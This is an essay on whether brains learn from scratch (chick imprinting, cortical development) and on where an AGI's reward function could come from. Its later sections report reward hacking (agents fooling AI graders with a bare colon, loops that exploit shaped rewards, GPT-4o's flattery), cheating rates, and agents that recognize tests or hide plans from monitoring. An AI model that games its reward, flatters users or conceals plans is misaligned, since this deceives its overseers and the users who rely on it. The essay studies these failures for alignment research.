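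*Embryonic Exposure to Valproic Acid Impairs Social Predispositions of Newly-Hatched Chicks* reports that chicks whose eggs were injected with valproic acid, an epilepsy drug, lacked the normal inborn social preferences but imprinted on artificial objects as well as untreated chicks did. The untreated chicks' average imprinting score was 0.635, on a scale where 0.5 means no preference. Since the inborn preferences and imprinting can each fail while the other continues, they must depend at least partly on different mechanisms.

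This is good evidence for an inborn guide that works alongside a learned memory. The guide also affects what the chick learns. Chicks become more attached to objects they already favor, and *The power of innate* reports that a preference for a natural-looking object is hard to reverse by showing the chick a less natural one.

Byrnes proposes that a detector in the midbrain guides imprinting, but the evidence doesn't establish that location. McCabe reports that researchers found no significant difference in activity in the tectum, the midbrain's main visual center, between chicks with and without the preference for a fowl. The preference for moving objects is associated with activity in the lateral septum, which Byrnes counts as part of the learning system. Activity in a region doesn't prove that the preference originates there, so the location remains uncertain. McCabe's *Filial Imprinting*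 (2026) also links processes inside the IMM to an inborn readiness to learn, so the region that stores the memory may also influence what the chick learns.

### Raising chicks and algorithms in the same room

Imprinting also shows how much a chick can learn from limited visual experience. In a 2013 experiment, Justin Wood raised chicks in chambers where the only object was a virtual one, shown on a screen from a limited range of angles. In the second week, he showed them that object from new angles alongside an unfamiliar object. The chicks usually went to the object they knew, even though its image from a new angle could differ more from the images they had seen than the unfamiliar object's image did.

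A chick might do this because it hatches with knowledge of how solid objects look when they turn. In 2021, Donsuk Lee, Wood and colleagues tested whether such knowledge is necessary by building a copy of the chamber in a video game engine. They recorded what an agent would see as it moved around and trained convolutional networks on the images. In 2023, Lalit Pandey, Samantha Wood and Justin Wood did the same with vision transformers, a more general type of network. These networks began with random connections and had no labels during this training, learning instead by treating images that came close together in time as related. Both types of network then recognized the object from new angles.

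The chick's success therefore doesn't require inborn knowledge of objects. The comparison slightly favored the networks, because the researchers trained a small additional classifier on labeled views to read out what the networks had learned, and chicks get no labels. It also shows only that learning is enough, and chicks might still use inborn knowledge. Experience does matter to real chicks, though. Samantha and Justin Wood found in 2018 that chicks raised with an object whose image jumped about instead of changing smoothly were worse at recognizing it from new angles.

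But chicks did better than learning algorithms on a harder test. In 2024 Manju Garimella, Justin Wood and colleagues raised chicks with one object on one background and found that they still recognized the object on new backgrounds. The team put several learning algorithms into simulated chicks in a matching virtual chamber, and all of them failed because they had learned the object and background together. Chicks must have something these algorithms lacked. It could be a better learning rule or an inborn way of separating objects from their surroundings. An inborn mechanism of this kind would count against learning from scratch if it were in the pallium.

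### Zador's objection

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *A critique of pure learning* (2019) that animals learn too little and too late for learning to explain most of their behavior. A spider can hunt soon after hatching, and a squirrel can jump from tree to tree within months. Zador thinks most animal behavior comes from evolved circuits, which genes build to work immediately or after a little experience. On this view, training an artificial network is more like evolution than like a child's learning.

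The obvious difficulty is storage. The human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with at least 10³ connections each, or 10¹⁴ connections. Choosing one target among 10¹¹ neurons takes about 37 bits, because 2³⁷ is roughly 10¹¹. A full list would therefore need:

10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

The human genome holds about 6 × 10⁹ bits, some 600,000 times too few to specify every connection in the brain. Specifying the roundworm's 302 neurons and roughly 7,000 connections would take only about 7 kilobytes, which fits easily in its genome.

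Zador and Byrnes agree that the genome is too small to specify the brain's wiring in full, but they draw different conclusions. Byrnes takes this limit as a sign that much of the fine wiring starts out random. Zador concludes that the genome stores short rules that generate useful wiring, and he calls the limit a "genomic bottleneck" that favors rules which work in many situations. In 2024 Sergey Shuvaev, Zador and colleagues demonstrated this kind of compression in artificial networks, using a small network to generate the connections of a larger one and reducing the information needed by several orders of magnitude. Before any training, the larger network sometimes performed nearly as well as a fully trained one. Genome size alone therefore can't settle the dispute, because a short description can produce either a blank learner or a partly trained one.

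Byrnes objects that Zador treats the brain as a whole and never considers that the cortex and brainstem might differ in how much they learn. This is a fair reply to Zador's spider and squirrel examples, because inborn behavior may come from structures outside the cortex. Zador's argument counts against Byrnes's view only if the cortex or pallium itself contains inborn content.

### What is in place before experience

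Some of the cortex's organization doesn't depend on its input. In 1999 Emily Miyashita-Lin, John Rubenstein and colleagues found that the usual differences in gene activity between areas appeared even in mouse embryos in which fibers from the thalamus never reached the cortex. In 2000 Kathie Bishop, Dennis O'Leary and colleagues found that the visual area shrank and areas nearer the front expanded in mice without the gene Emx2. The areas are therefore not interchangeable at first. Byrnes can accept this, because a learner may have different settings in different places, but it counts against the view that the cortex starts out the same everywhere.

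A more serious challenge is that neurons in the visual cortex can be tuned to edges before an animal has seen anything. A commenter on Byrnes's post cited animals whose eyelids researchers had sewn shut. Byrnes asked whether the tuning would still appear without retinal waves, bursts of activity that sweep across the retina before the eyes open. These waves could train the cortex as images would. The commenter replied that blocking them seriously disrupts the visual cortex, and that mice with badly patterned waves fail to follow moving stripes. In 2021 Xinxin Ge, Michael Crair and colleagues found that shortly before young mice open their eyes, the waves tend to flow across the retina as the scene does when an animal moves forward.

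If retinal waves do the tuning, the visual cortex learns from scratch but is already partly trained when the eyes open. The genome doesn't need to store the connections, because it can build a retina that generates practice images. This is consistent with Byrnes's claim, since he allows for learning before birth, but it makes his claim much less different from Zador's. Both would then say that evolution prepares the cortex for the world before the animal encounters it. The commenter also doubted that a growing brain is untrained at any single moment.

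Faces are a better test than edges, because no known retinal wave resembles a face. Monkeys normally have patches of cortex that respond mainly to faces. In 2017 Michael Arcaro, Margaret Livingstone and colleagues reported that monkeys raised without seeing faces, by keepers who wore welding masks, developed patches for hands but not for faces. This is strong evidence that experience determines what those patches respond to. Yoichi Sugita had reported in 2008 that monkeys raised without seeing faces still preferred looking at them, but Arcaro's monkeys looked more at hands. If Sugita's result is right, the preference could come from outside the cortex, as it may in chicks.

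The clearest evidence against Byrnes's view is the apparently inborn timing code for song in the zebra finch's auditory pallium. Byrnes expects a few minor exceptions, and this could be one. Many such cases, or a single case involving a concept like "predator" or "mother", would be much harder to reconcile with his view.

The most direct test would be to silence part of the cortex or pallium in a newborn animal while it does something useful that it hasn't had a chance to learn. If the behavior stopped, and the silenced area had been doing more than keeping other circuits active, that area would have been partly trained at birth or hatching. Blocking spontaneous neural activity beforehand would show whether this training came from signals such as retinal waves.

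### Whether a builder needs to know

Whether the cortex and the bird pallium learn from scratch affects how much of the brain an engineer would have to understand. Either way, the engineer could start a network with random connections or copy them from a trained one. Byrnes argues that a learning algorithm is far simpler than the knowledge it produces, just as the rule for training a neural network is far simpler than the trained network. If the cortex learns from scratch, copying its learning rule and rough wiring might be enough. If it starts partly trained, an engineer who copied only the rule and wiring would get a slower learner than a human infant, and would have to find the missing content or make up for it with more data.

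The answer matters more for the reward function. If animals have inborn concepts in the cortex, evolution may have attached some drives directly to those concepts, and the brain's inborn detectors would then be a less complete guide for designing an agent's drives. But an engineer doesn't need a concept to be inborn to attach a drive to it. They could mark a learned concept as good after training, as Byrnes once proposed, and then copy the result into every later agent.

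## Where an artificial reward function could come from

An engineer who had copied the cortex's learning rule would still need a reward function, and the research literature offers little help in designing one. According to *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning probably spends a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to maximize it. Byrnes sees the same imbalance in neuroscience, where researchers interested in AI mostly study how the brain learns from reward and almost nobody studies the reward function itself. He wants reward function design to become its own field. Designers can get a reward function in four ways: writing it by hand, searching for one as evolution did, training one on people's judgments, or copying one from human social instincts.

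### Rewards written by hand

For some tasks, a programmer can state the goal exactly. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, gives the example of chess, where a win earns 1, a loss −1 and every other position 0. Protecting the queen then matters only as far as it helps the agent win.

Driving is harder to score. In *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox imagines a rule that gives a car 1 point for each stretch of progress and subtracts 1 for a crash. A car that covers four stretches and then crashes ends with 3 points, while a car that stays parked has 0. Knox and four colleagues checked nine published reward functions for self-driving and found that seven of the functions gave a higher total to a drive that crashed halfway than to a car that never moved.

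A bigger penalty corrects that comparison, but a car that crashes often may still score higher by driving than by staying parked. Suppose the reward is 10 for arriving, −50 for crashing and 0 for staying parked. A car that crashes on one drive in ten averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 per drive, and driving scores higher than staying parked at any crash rate below one in six. To lower that break-even rate to one crash in a million drives, the designer would need a penalty of about 10 million. Some learning programs also clip every reward to a narrow range, such as −1 to 1, which would make a crash only as bad as an arrival is good.

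Designers often add hints about how to do the task to the reward function, a practice called reward shaping. If an agent in a maze gets 1 point for each step toward the exit and 0 for any other step, it can earn more by walking back and forth forever than by leaving. Subtracting 1 point for every step until it leaves avoids this problem. Knox therefore advises designers to reward only the outcome, but 13 of the 19 driving papers his team reviewed included hints.

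In a survey of 24 experts, 92% had designed their most recent reward function by trial and error, which means training an agent, watching what it does and adjusting the numbers. Knox found that this can fit a reward function too closely to one learning program, so the function that works best with that program does worse with another. Trial and error also requires a designer who can see the mistake and an agent whose mistakes do little harm.

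### Curiosity as a hand-written reward

A hand-written rule can also refer to the agent's own predictions. A curiosity bonus rewards the agent for wrongly predicting what it will observe next. A room might yield a reward of 0.9 on the first visit, when the agent predicts it badly, but only 0.1 on the tenth, because the world model has improved. The agent then has a reason to go somewhere else. *Reward Function Design* cites curiosity as a rare example in the textbooks of a reward that depends on more than outward behavior and the state of the world.

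In 2018 Yuri Burda and colleagues trained agents on curiosity alone in 54 games and other simulated environments. The agents often made progress in the games without receiving the score. One likely reason is that losing a life sent them back to opening scenes they could already predict. A related method, combined with the game's score, beat the average human player at Montezuma's Revenge, where points are so rare that most learning agents had earned almost none.

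In the best-known failure, which comes from the same research, the agent took much longer to find the goal in a maze when the team added a television and gave the agent a remote control. The channels changed at random, so its predictions never improved and the bonus never shrank. Later methods reduce this problem by rewarding improvement in the agent's predictions instead of prediction error. But no version of curiosity gives an agent a reason to treat people well, so curiosity can supply only part of a reward function.

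### An evaluator that evolved

In 1991 David Ackley and Michael Littman let a computer search for the reward function. *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life* (Mitchell and Forrest, 1993) describes their simulated creatures, which moved around a grid among food, predators and hiding places. Each creature had two neural networks. The evaluation network scored how good the creature's situation was, and its inherited connections stayed fixed. The action network chose moves and learned throughout the creature's life. If a step toward food raised the score from 0.2 to 0.5, the increase of 0.3 acted as the reward, and the creature became more likely to make that move again.

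Ackley and Littman set no target for the creatures. Those that ate enough and escaped predators had offspring, which inherited both networks with small mutations. Populations that could both evolve and learn took the longest to die out. Those that could only learn lasted almost as long, and those that could only evolve died out much sooner. The small gap between the first two suggests that in this world, evolving a better evaluator helped much less than being able to learn at all.

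In the longer runs, evolution also made part of the evaluator unnecessary. Early on, most creatures shared the genes for "being near food is good", since they needed that standard to learn to approach food. Later creatures approached food from birth, and the genes for the standard began to vary. An outer search preserves a goal only while the goal improves results. A designer who relied on such a search could therefore end up with agents that behave well in familiar situations but have lost the standard that would guide them in new ones.

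Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, pointed out that Ackley and Littman had made evaluation easy by giving the evaluator the creature's health and energy, the quantities that determined death and reproduction. Batali and Grundy's agents lived in abstract worlds with 16 states and 4 actions, and nothing in the input marked which features affected reproduction. In some of these worlds, the agents still evolved fairly accurate evaluators. The evaluators also contained systematic distortions, which often improved behavior because they encoded useful strategies.

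### When the true objective makes a poor reward

Those distortions are useful, which is a problem for the advice to reward only the outcome. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010), Singh, Lewis and colleagues defined the best reward function as the one whose agent scores highest on the designer's true objective over its lifetime. They then tested whether this reward function was the same as the objective.

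In one experiment, a simulated bird lives on a 3 × 3 grid with three dead-end corridors. A worm is at the end of one of them, and the bird can't see it without going there. As soon as the bird eats the worm, a new one appears in one of the other two corridors. The designers' objective is the number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps. The bird plans with a learned world model that treats its current observation as the complete state of the world, so the model can't keep track of which corridors the bird has just checked.

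The researchers considered rewards with two terms, one for eating and one for novelty. The novelty term was 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took that action in that place. Repeating an action in the same place after 2 steps earns 0.5, and repeating it after 10 steps earns 0.9.

| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on novelty | Average worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, so the bird moves at random | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
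| The true objective | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| The best one found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The bird that received the true objective as its reward did far worse than one that moved at random. Its model predicted food where it had eaten before, so it got stuck. The bird with a novelty term in its reward had an equally wrong model, but the term kept it moving systematically from corridor to corridor.

A second experiment had a similar result with a simpler learner. Food was inside boxes, and an agent had to open a closed box and eat at once, before the food escaped. Of 54,000 reward functions, the best one rewarded opening a box as well as eating. In one version there was no food for the first half of the agent's life, and the agent spent that time running between the boxes and opening them. By the time food appeared, it had already learned to reach the boxes and open them. Some other reward functions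 made agents open boxes even more often, but those agents didn't stop to eat.

These results are compatible with Knox's warning about hints. Singh and colleagues kept a hint only if it improved the true objective across many lifetimes, which Knox lists among the safe ways to use shaping. Most designers who add hints by hand don't check them this way.

Singh and colleagues conclude that a major role of rewards found by search is to make up for an agent's limits, such as a short life or a poor model. This is a problem for AGI because a reward function fitted to a weak agent may be wrong for a strong one. The strong agent no longer needs a bonus for novelty, for example, but still receives it.

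### What programs search for now

Recent searches use language models to write candidate reward functions. In 2023 Jason Ma and colleagues had GPT-4 write reward functions as code for 29 simulated robot tasks, then revise the code based on how robots trained with it performed. GPT-4's reward functions beat those written by human experts on 83% of the tasks. This method needs a way to score success. *REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to tasks that are hard to score, such as driving well, by using people's feedback to choose which reward functions to keep.

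A search can also improve one piece of a reward. In adversarial imitation, a network learns to tell an agent's behavior from an expert's, and a formula turns the network's score, x, into the agent's reward. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) reports a three-hour search over 200 such formulas, which settled on:

r(x) = 0.5 × sigmoid(x) × (tanh(x) + 1)

A score of 2 gives a reward of 0.86, a score of 0 gives 0.25, and a score of −2 gives 0.002, so behavior that looks unlike the expert's gets almost no reward. Agents that used the formula outperformed the best earlier method by 12.5%.

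Most of the recent progress, however, concerns the learning rule. *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) used automated search to find a rule that beat human-designed ones on Atari games and also worked in games outside the search. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson, 2026) barred its search from using critics or temporal-difference errors and still found rules that competed with standard ones. In *RLDISCOVER* (2026), the median gain over the researchers' own baseline was 39.8% across 17 tasks. These methods change how an agent learns from reward, but not the reward itself. They could speed up work on capable agents without making it clearer what those agents should be rewarded for.

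Searching for the reward function of an AGI would also take a lot of resources and could be dangerous. Each candidate needs an agent that lives long enough to show what the reward leads to, and a very capable agent with a bad candidate could do harm before the search discarded it. The designer must still choose what the search measures. *Out of Control*, a book on artificial evolution, reports that when Ackley edited the genes of his evolved creatures by hand, the edited creatures scored higher as individuals than any before them, but their populations were always smaller. Whether the edit was an improvement depends on whether the designer cared more about individual scores or population size.

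### Learning a reward from people's choices

When nobody can write down what they want, they may still recognize it, and a reward model can learn from their choices. In the standard method, which Van Roy sets out, the model gives each output a score r, and the difference between two scores determines the predicted choice:

P(person prefers B to A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_B − r_A))

The loss is −ln P, where P is the probability the model gave to the answer the person chose. Suppose the model scores answer A at 1.0 and answer B at 0.5, which gives B a 38% probability of being chosen, and the person chooses B. Training raises B's score and lowers A's by the same amount, in proportion to 1 − P. With a learning rate of 1, each score moves by 0.62.

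| | Score of A | Score of B | Predicted chance of choosing B | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 1.00 | 0.50 | 38% | 0.97 |
| After the update | 0.38 | 1.12 | 68% | 0.39 |

In practice a neural network produces the scores, so each update also changes the scores of similar answers. This lets a few thousand judgments cover millions of outputs. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is hard to define in code. They used about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour to make.

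The same researchers trained an agent that failed at the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The player has to climb a ladder to reach a key, and people who compared short clips preferred those in which the player got closer to the key. The trained agent climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there. Van Roy explains that the reward model rewarded a means instead of the end, as when a user rewards trips to the gym instead of health.

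Even a slight mistake of this kind can ruin the result. For example, in a simplified version with invented numbers, each round trip to the key takes 100 steps. The key has a reward of 50 and the step at the top of the ladder has a reward of −1, but the reward model wrongly gives the ladder 2.5.

| Plan | True reward per step | Learned reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Keep fetching the key | (50 − 1) / 100 = 0.49 | (50 + 2.5) / 100 = 0.525 |
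| Stay on the ladder | −1 | 2.5 |

The reward model still scores the key far above the ladder, but the agent can collect the smaller reward at every step. Van Roy and Henrik Marklund proposed a remedy in 2024. They assume that people judge a clip by its rewards plus the value of the situation in which it ends, and their model learns separate estimates of reward and value from the same choices. The top of the ladder can then have a high value but no reward.

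### Over-optimization and AI graders

Researchers measured a more general problem in 2022. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used one large reward model as a stand-in for human judgment and trained smaller models on its choices. They then optimized a language model against the smaller ones. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the score from the stand-in rose at first and then fell. For the simplest method, which generates many answers and keeps the best, they fitted this curve:

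R = d(α − βd)

R is the improvement in true quality, and d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the language model's usual ones. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, quality peaks at d = 2 and returns to its starting level at d = 4. Larger reward models and more human choices reduced the decline.

That work used small models by today's standards, but companies still run into versions of the problem. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o within days because it flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this weakened another reward that had limited flattery.

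By then, language models had taken over much of the grading from people. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, people write principles and an AI judges outputs by them. In 2025 Anisha Gunjal and colleagues gave an AI grader a separate checklist for each question, and the model they trained this way did better on medical questions than one trained on a single overall rating per answer. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude and said that Claude uses it to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses.

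An AI grader can apply a principle such as "don't mislead the user" to situations the principle's writers never considered, and it can read far more than a person could. It can also make mistakes no person would. In 2025 Yulai Zhao and colleagues found that several AI graders would accept a lone colon, or an opening such as "Thought process:", as a correct answer to a math problem. They noticed this when a model in training stopped solving problems and wrote only such openings.

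Models trained with these methods cheat at very different rates. In tests that the security company Gray Swan reported in December 2026, the rate ranged from 0.8% of runs for one model to 62.8% for another, so frequent cheating isn't inevitable. The tests don't establish how much of this difference is due to the reward function, because the models also differ in size, training text, practice tasks and much else.

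### Copying human social instincts

Byrnes looks to the human reward function as a model because it sometimes produces real concern for others. His 2024 sketch, *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, proposes that inborn circuits use learned predictors to detect when a person is thinking about someone else and what feeling accompanies the thought. He now divides the resulting social reward into several kinds. Sympathy Reward makes people feel good when they believe a friend is happy and bad when they believe a friend is suffering. Approval Reward makes them feel good when they believe a friend or someone they admire thinks well of them.

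Both depend on what a person believes. In an example from *Reward Function Design*, an important person says something confusing, and an hour later the listener realizes that it was a compliment. The listener gets the reward at that moment, though nothing outside has changed. People can also get a fainter version of the same reward by imagining how they would look to someone they admire. Byrnes guesses that some people do this 10,000 times a day, often without noticing, and that it makes up much of what they call pride.

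A reward function that responded only to what the senses detect would not have this effect for long. If it penalized only spiders in view, a learner might at first dislike hidden spiders too, because the two ideas are similar. But the penalty would stop whenever the learner closed its eyes, so it would soon learn that hidden spiders are fine. In Byrnes's model, the learned predictor feeds into the reward function, so the belief that a spider is near triggers a real penalty each time. The same arrangement would keep an agent from learning that unseen suffering doesn't matter.

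An engineer could try to build this by training a small network to read an agent's internal activity and estimate how the agent expects a plan to affect someone. Suppose finishing a job earns a reward of 1, the agent expects its plan to cause a user 0.8 units of distress, and the reward function subtracts twice that amount. The total reward is 1 − 1.6 = −0.6, even if no camera would record the distress and the user would never complain.

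People also feel proud of what they are doing now, whatever comes of it later. Byrnes thinks an agent needs some desires like this. He once outlined an agent that rates each plan both by how many paperclips it would produce and by how well it fits the idea "the humans will remain in control". An agent that cared only about the final state could take control from people and return it at the end. The second rating would count against that plan because people lose control along the way.

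The best evidence for this source is that people are often kind when they have nothing to gain. But Approval Reward can also support cruelty. Someone may feel proud of mocking a stranger for wearing skinny jeans because their friends prefer baggy ones, and worse cruelty can feel rewarding for the same reason. A reward that depends on thoughts also gives people a reason not to think about those they hurt. Nobody has yet shown that a capable artificial agent with such a reward behaves better than one without it.

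### The brain map that would test the sketch

Byrnes describes his account of social instincts as armchair hypothesizing and says it needs experimental data, especially from connectomics, the mapping of every connection between neurons in a piece of brain. He would need maps of the hypothalamus and brainstem that identify the type of each cell. Most existing maps don't cover these regions. In 2024 researchers completed a map of an adult fly's brain, and in 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimeter of mouse visual cortex, with more than 500 million connections.

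His sketch implies that such a map should contain small groups of cells that can influence dopamine neurons. These cells should receive signals from inborn detectors for other animals of the same species and from learned predictors in areas such as the amygdala. If a thorough map contained no such cells, the sketch would be wrong at least in its details.

After finding the cells, researchers would still have to test what their signals mean, because a wiring diagram doesn't show that. They would need to record the cells while a mouse was with a companion and again while it only expected one. They would also need to silence them and see whether the mouse stopped reacting to a companion's distress but still reacted to its own pain. The mouse cells that respond to isolation would be a reasonable place to start. Approval Reward is harder to test, since it isn't clear that mice have anything like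 pride, and researchers can't trace or silence human cells as freely.

### Fixed rules and learned judgments

A capable agent will meet things its designers never thought of. The four sources handle these differently, as the table shows for a new kind of fraud.

| Source | Response to a new kind of fraud | How the standard can fail later |
|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | None, unless the fraud changes something the rule measures | It keeps its original mistakes |
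| Found by search | None, unless something similar affected results during the search | It stays fitted to the weaker agents in the search |
| Learned from people | A grader may recognize it as fraud | The agent finds outputs that fool the grader, or retraining shifts the standard |
| Copied from social instincts | The agent's own concept of a victim can trigger a fixed rule | The signals that the rule depends on shift as the agent's concepts change |

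A fixed rule is easier to inspect, and flattery doesn't affect it. But a rule about voltages or game scores can't cover fraud unless the designer connects it to something that has learned what fraud is. For an agent with open-ended work, the designer therefore mostly has to choose which part of the reward function to fix. In Byrnes's model, the rule that a friend's suffering is bad is fixed, and learning supplies the information about who is suffering.

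The learned part of a reward function can still fail after it is frozen. When Christiano and colleagues stopped collecting human judgments early in training, some agents learning the game Pong avoided losing points but never tried to score, which led to extremely long rallies. These agents had moved into situations that the reward model had not learned to judge. New human judgments can correct this, but they also give a capable agent a reason to influence the people who make them, which is the central worry about rewards that depend only on outward behavior.

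Van Roy suggests an agent that keeps track of how unsure it is about what people want and asks before it acts. In the story of King Midas, such a genie would have checked whether the king really wanted his food to turn to gold. This is a good way to prevent honest mistakes, and it works with a reward from any of the four sources. But the agent has to judge its own uncertainty accurately, because it won't ask if it is confidently wrong.

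### What would show that a source works

A commenter on *We need a field of Reward Function Design* observed that most alignment research on language models examines the few reward schemes already in use and seldom tries others. To isolate the effect of the reward, researchers could train several copies of one pretrained model on the same tasks with different reward functions, including one that depends on the model's thoughts. They would then give each copy chances to cheat in ways its reward function could not detect but an independent check could. If the copy whose reward depended on its thoughts cheated much less than the others, the reward would be the likely reason.

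The researchers would then have to repeat the experiment with more capable models. For each source, they would plot the reward alongside a measure of real quality not used in training, as Gao and his colleagues did. A source whose reward kept matching real quality as the agents improved would deserve more trust than one that did well only with today's agents.

Behavior becomes weaker evidence once an agent can recognize a test. Researchers would then need to examine its internal activity for plans it hasn't acted on, using a method that played no part in training. This is especially difficult in Byrnes's approach, because if the reward function already uses readings of the agent's thoughts, training may teach the agent to think in ways that earn reward. Researchers couldn't then rely on the same readings to check for hidden plans.

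A learned reward function with a small average error can still lead an agent to a bad plan. In the ladder example, the learned reward was right about the key and off by only 3.5 points out of 50 about the ladder, yet the plan with the highest learned reward was the worst one available. Researchers would have to show what happens under the best plan the agent can find, and a more capable agent can find plans that they have not thought to check.
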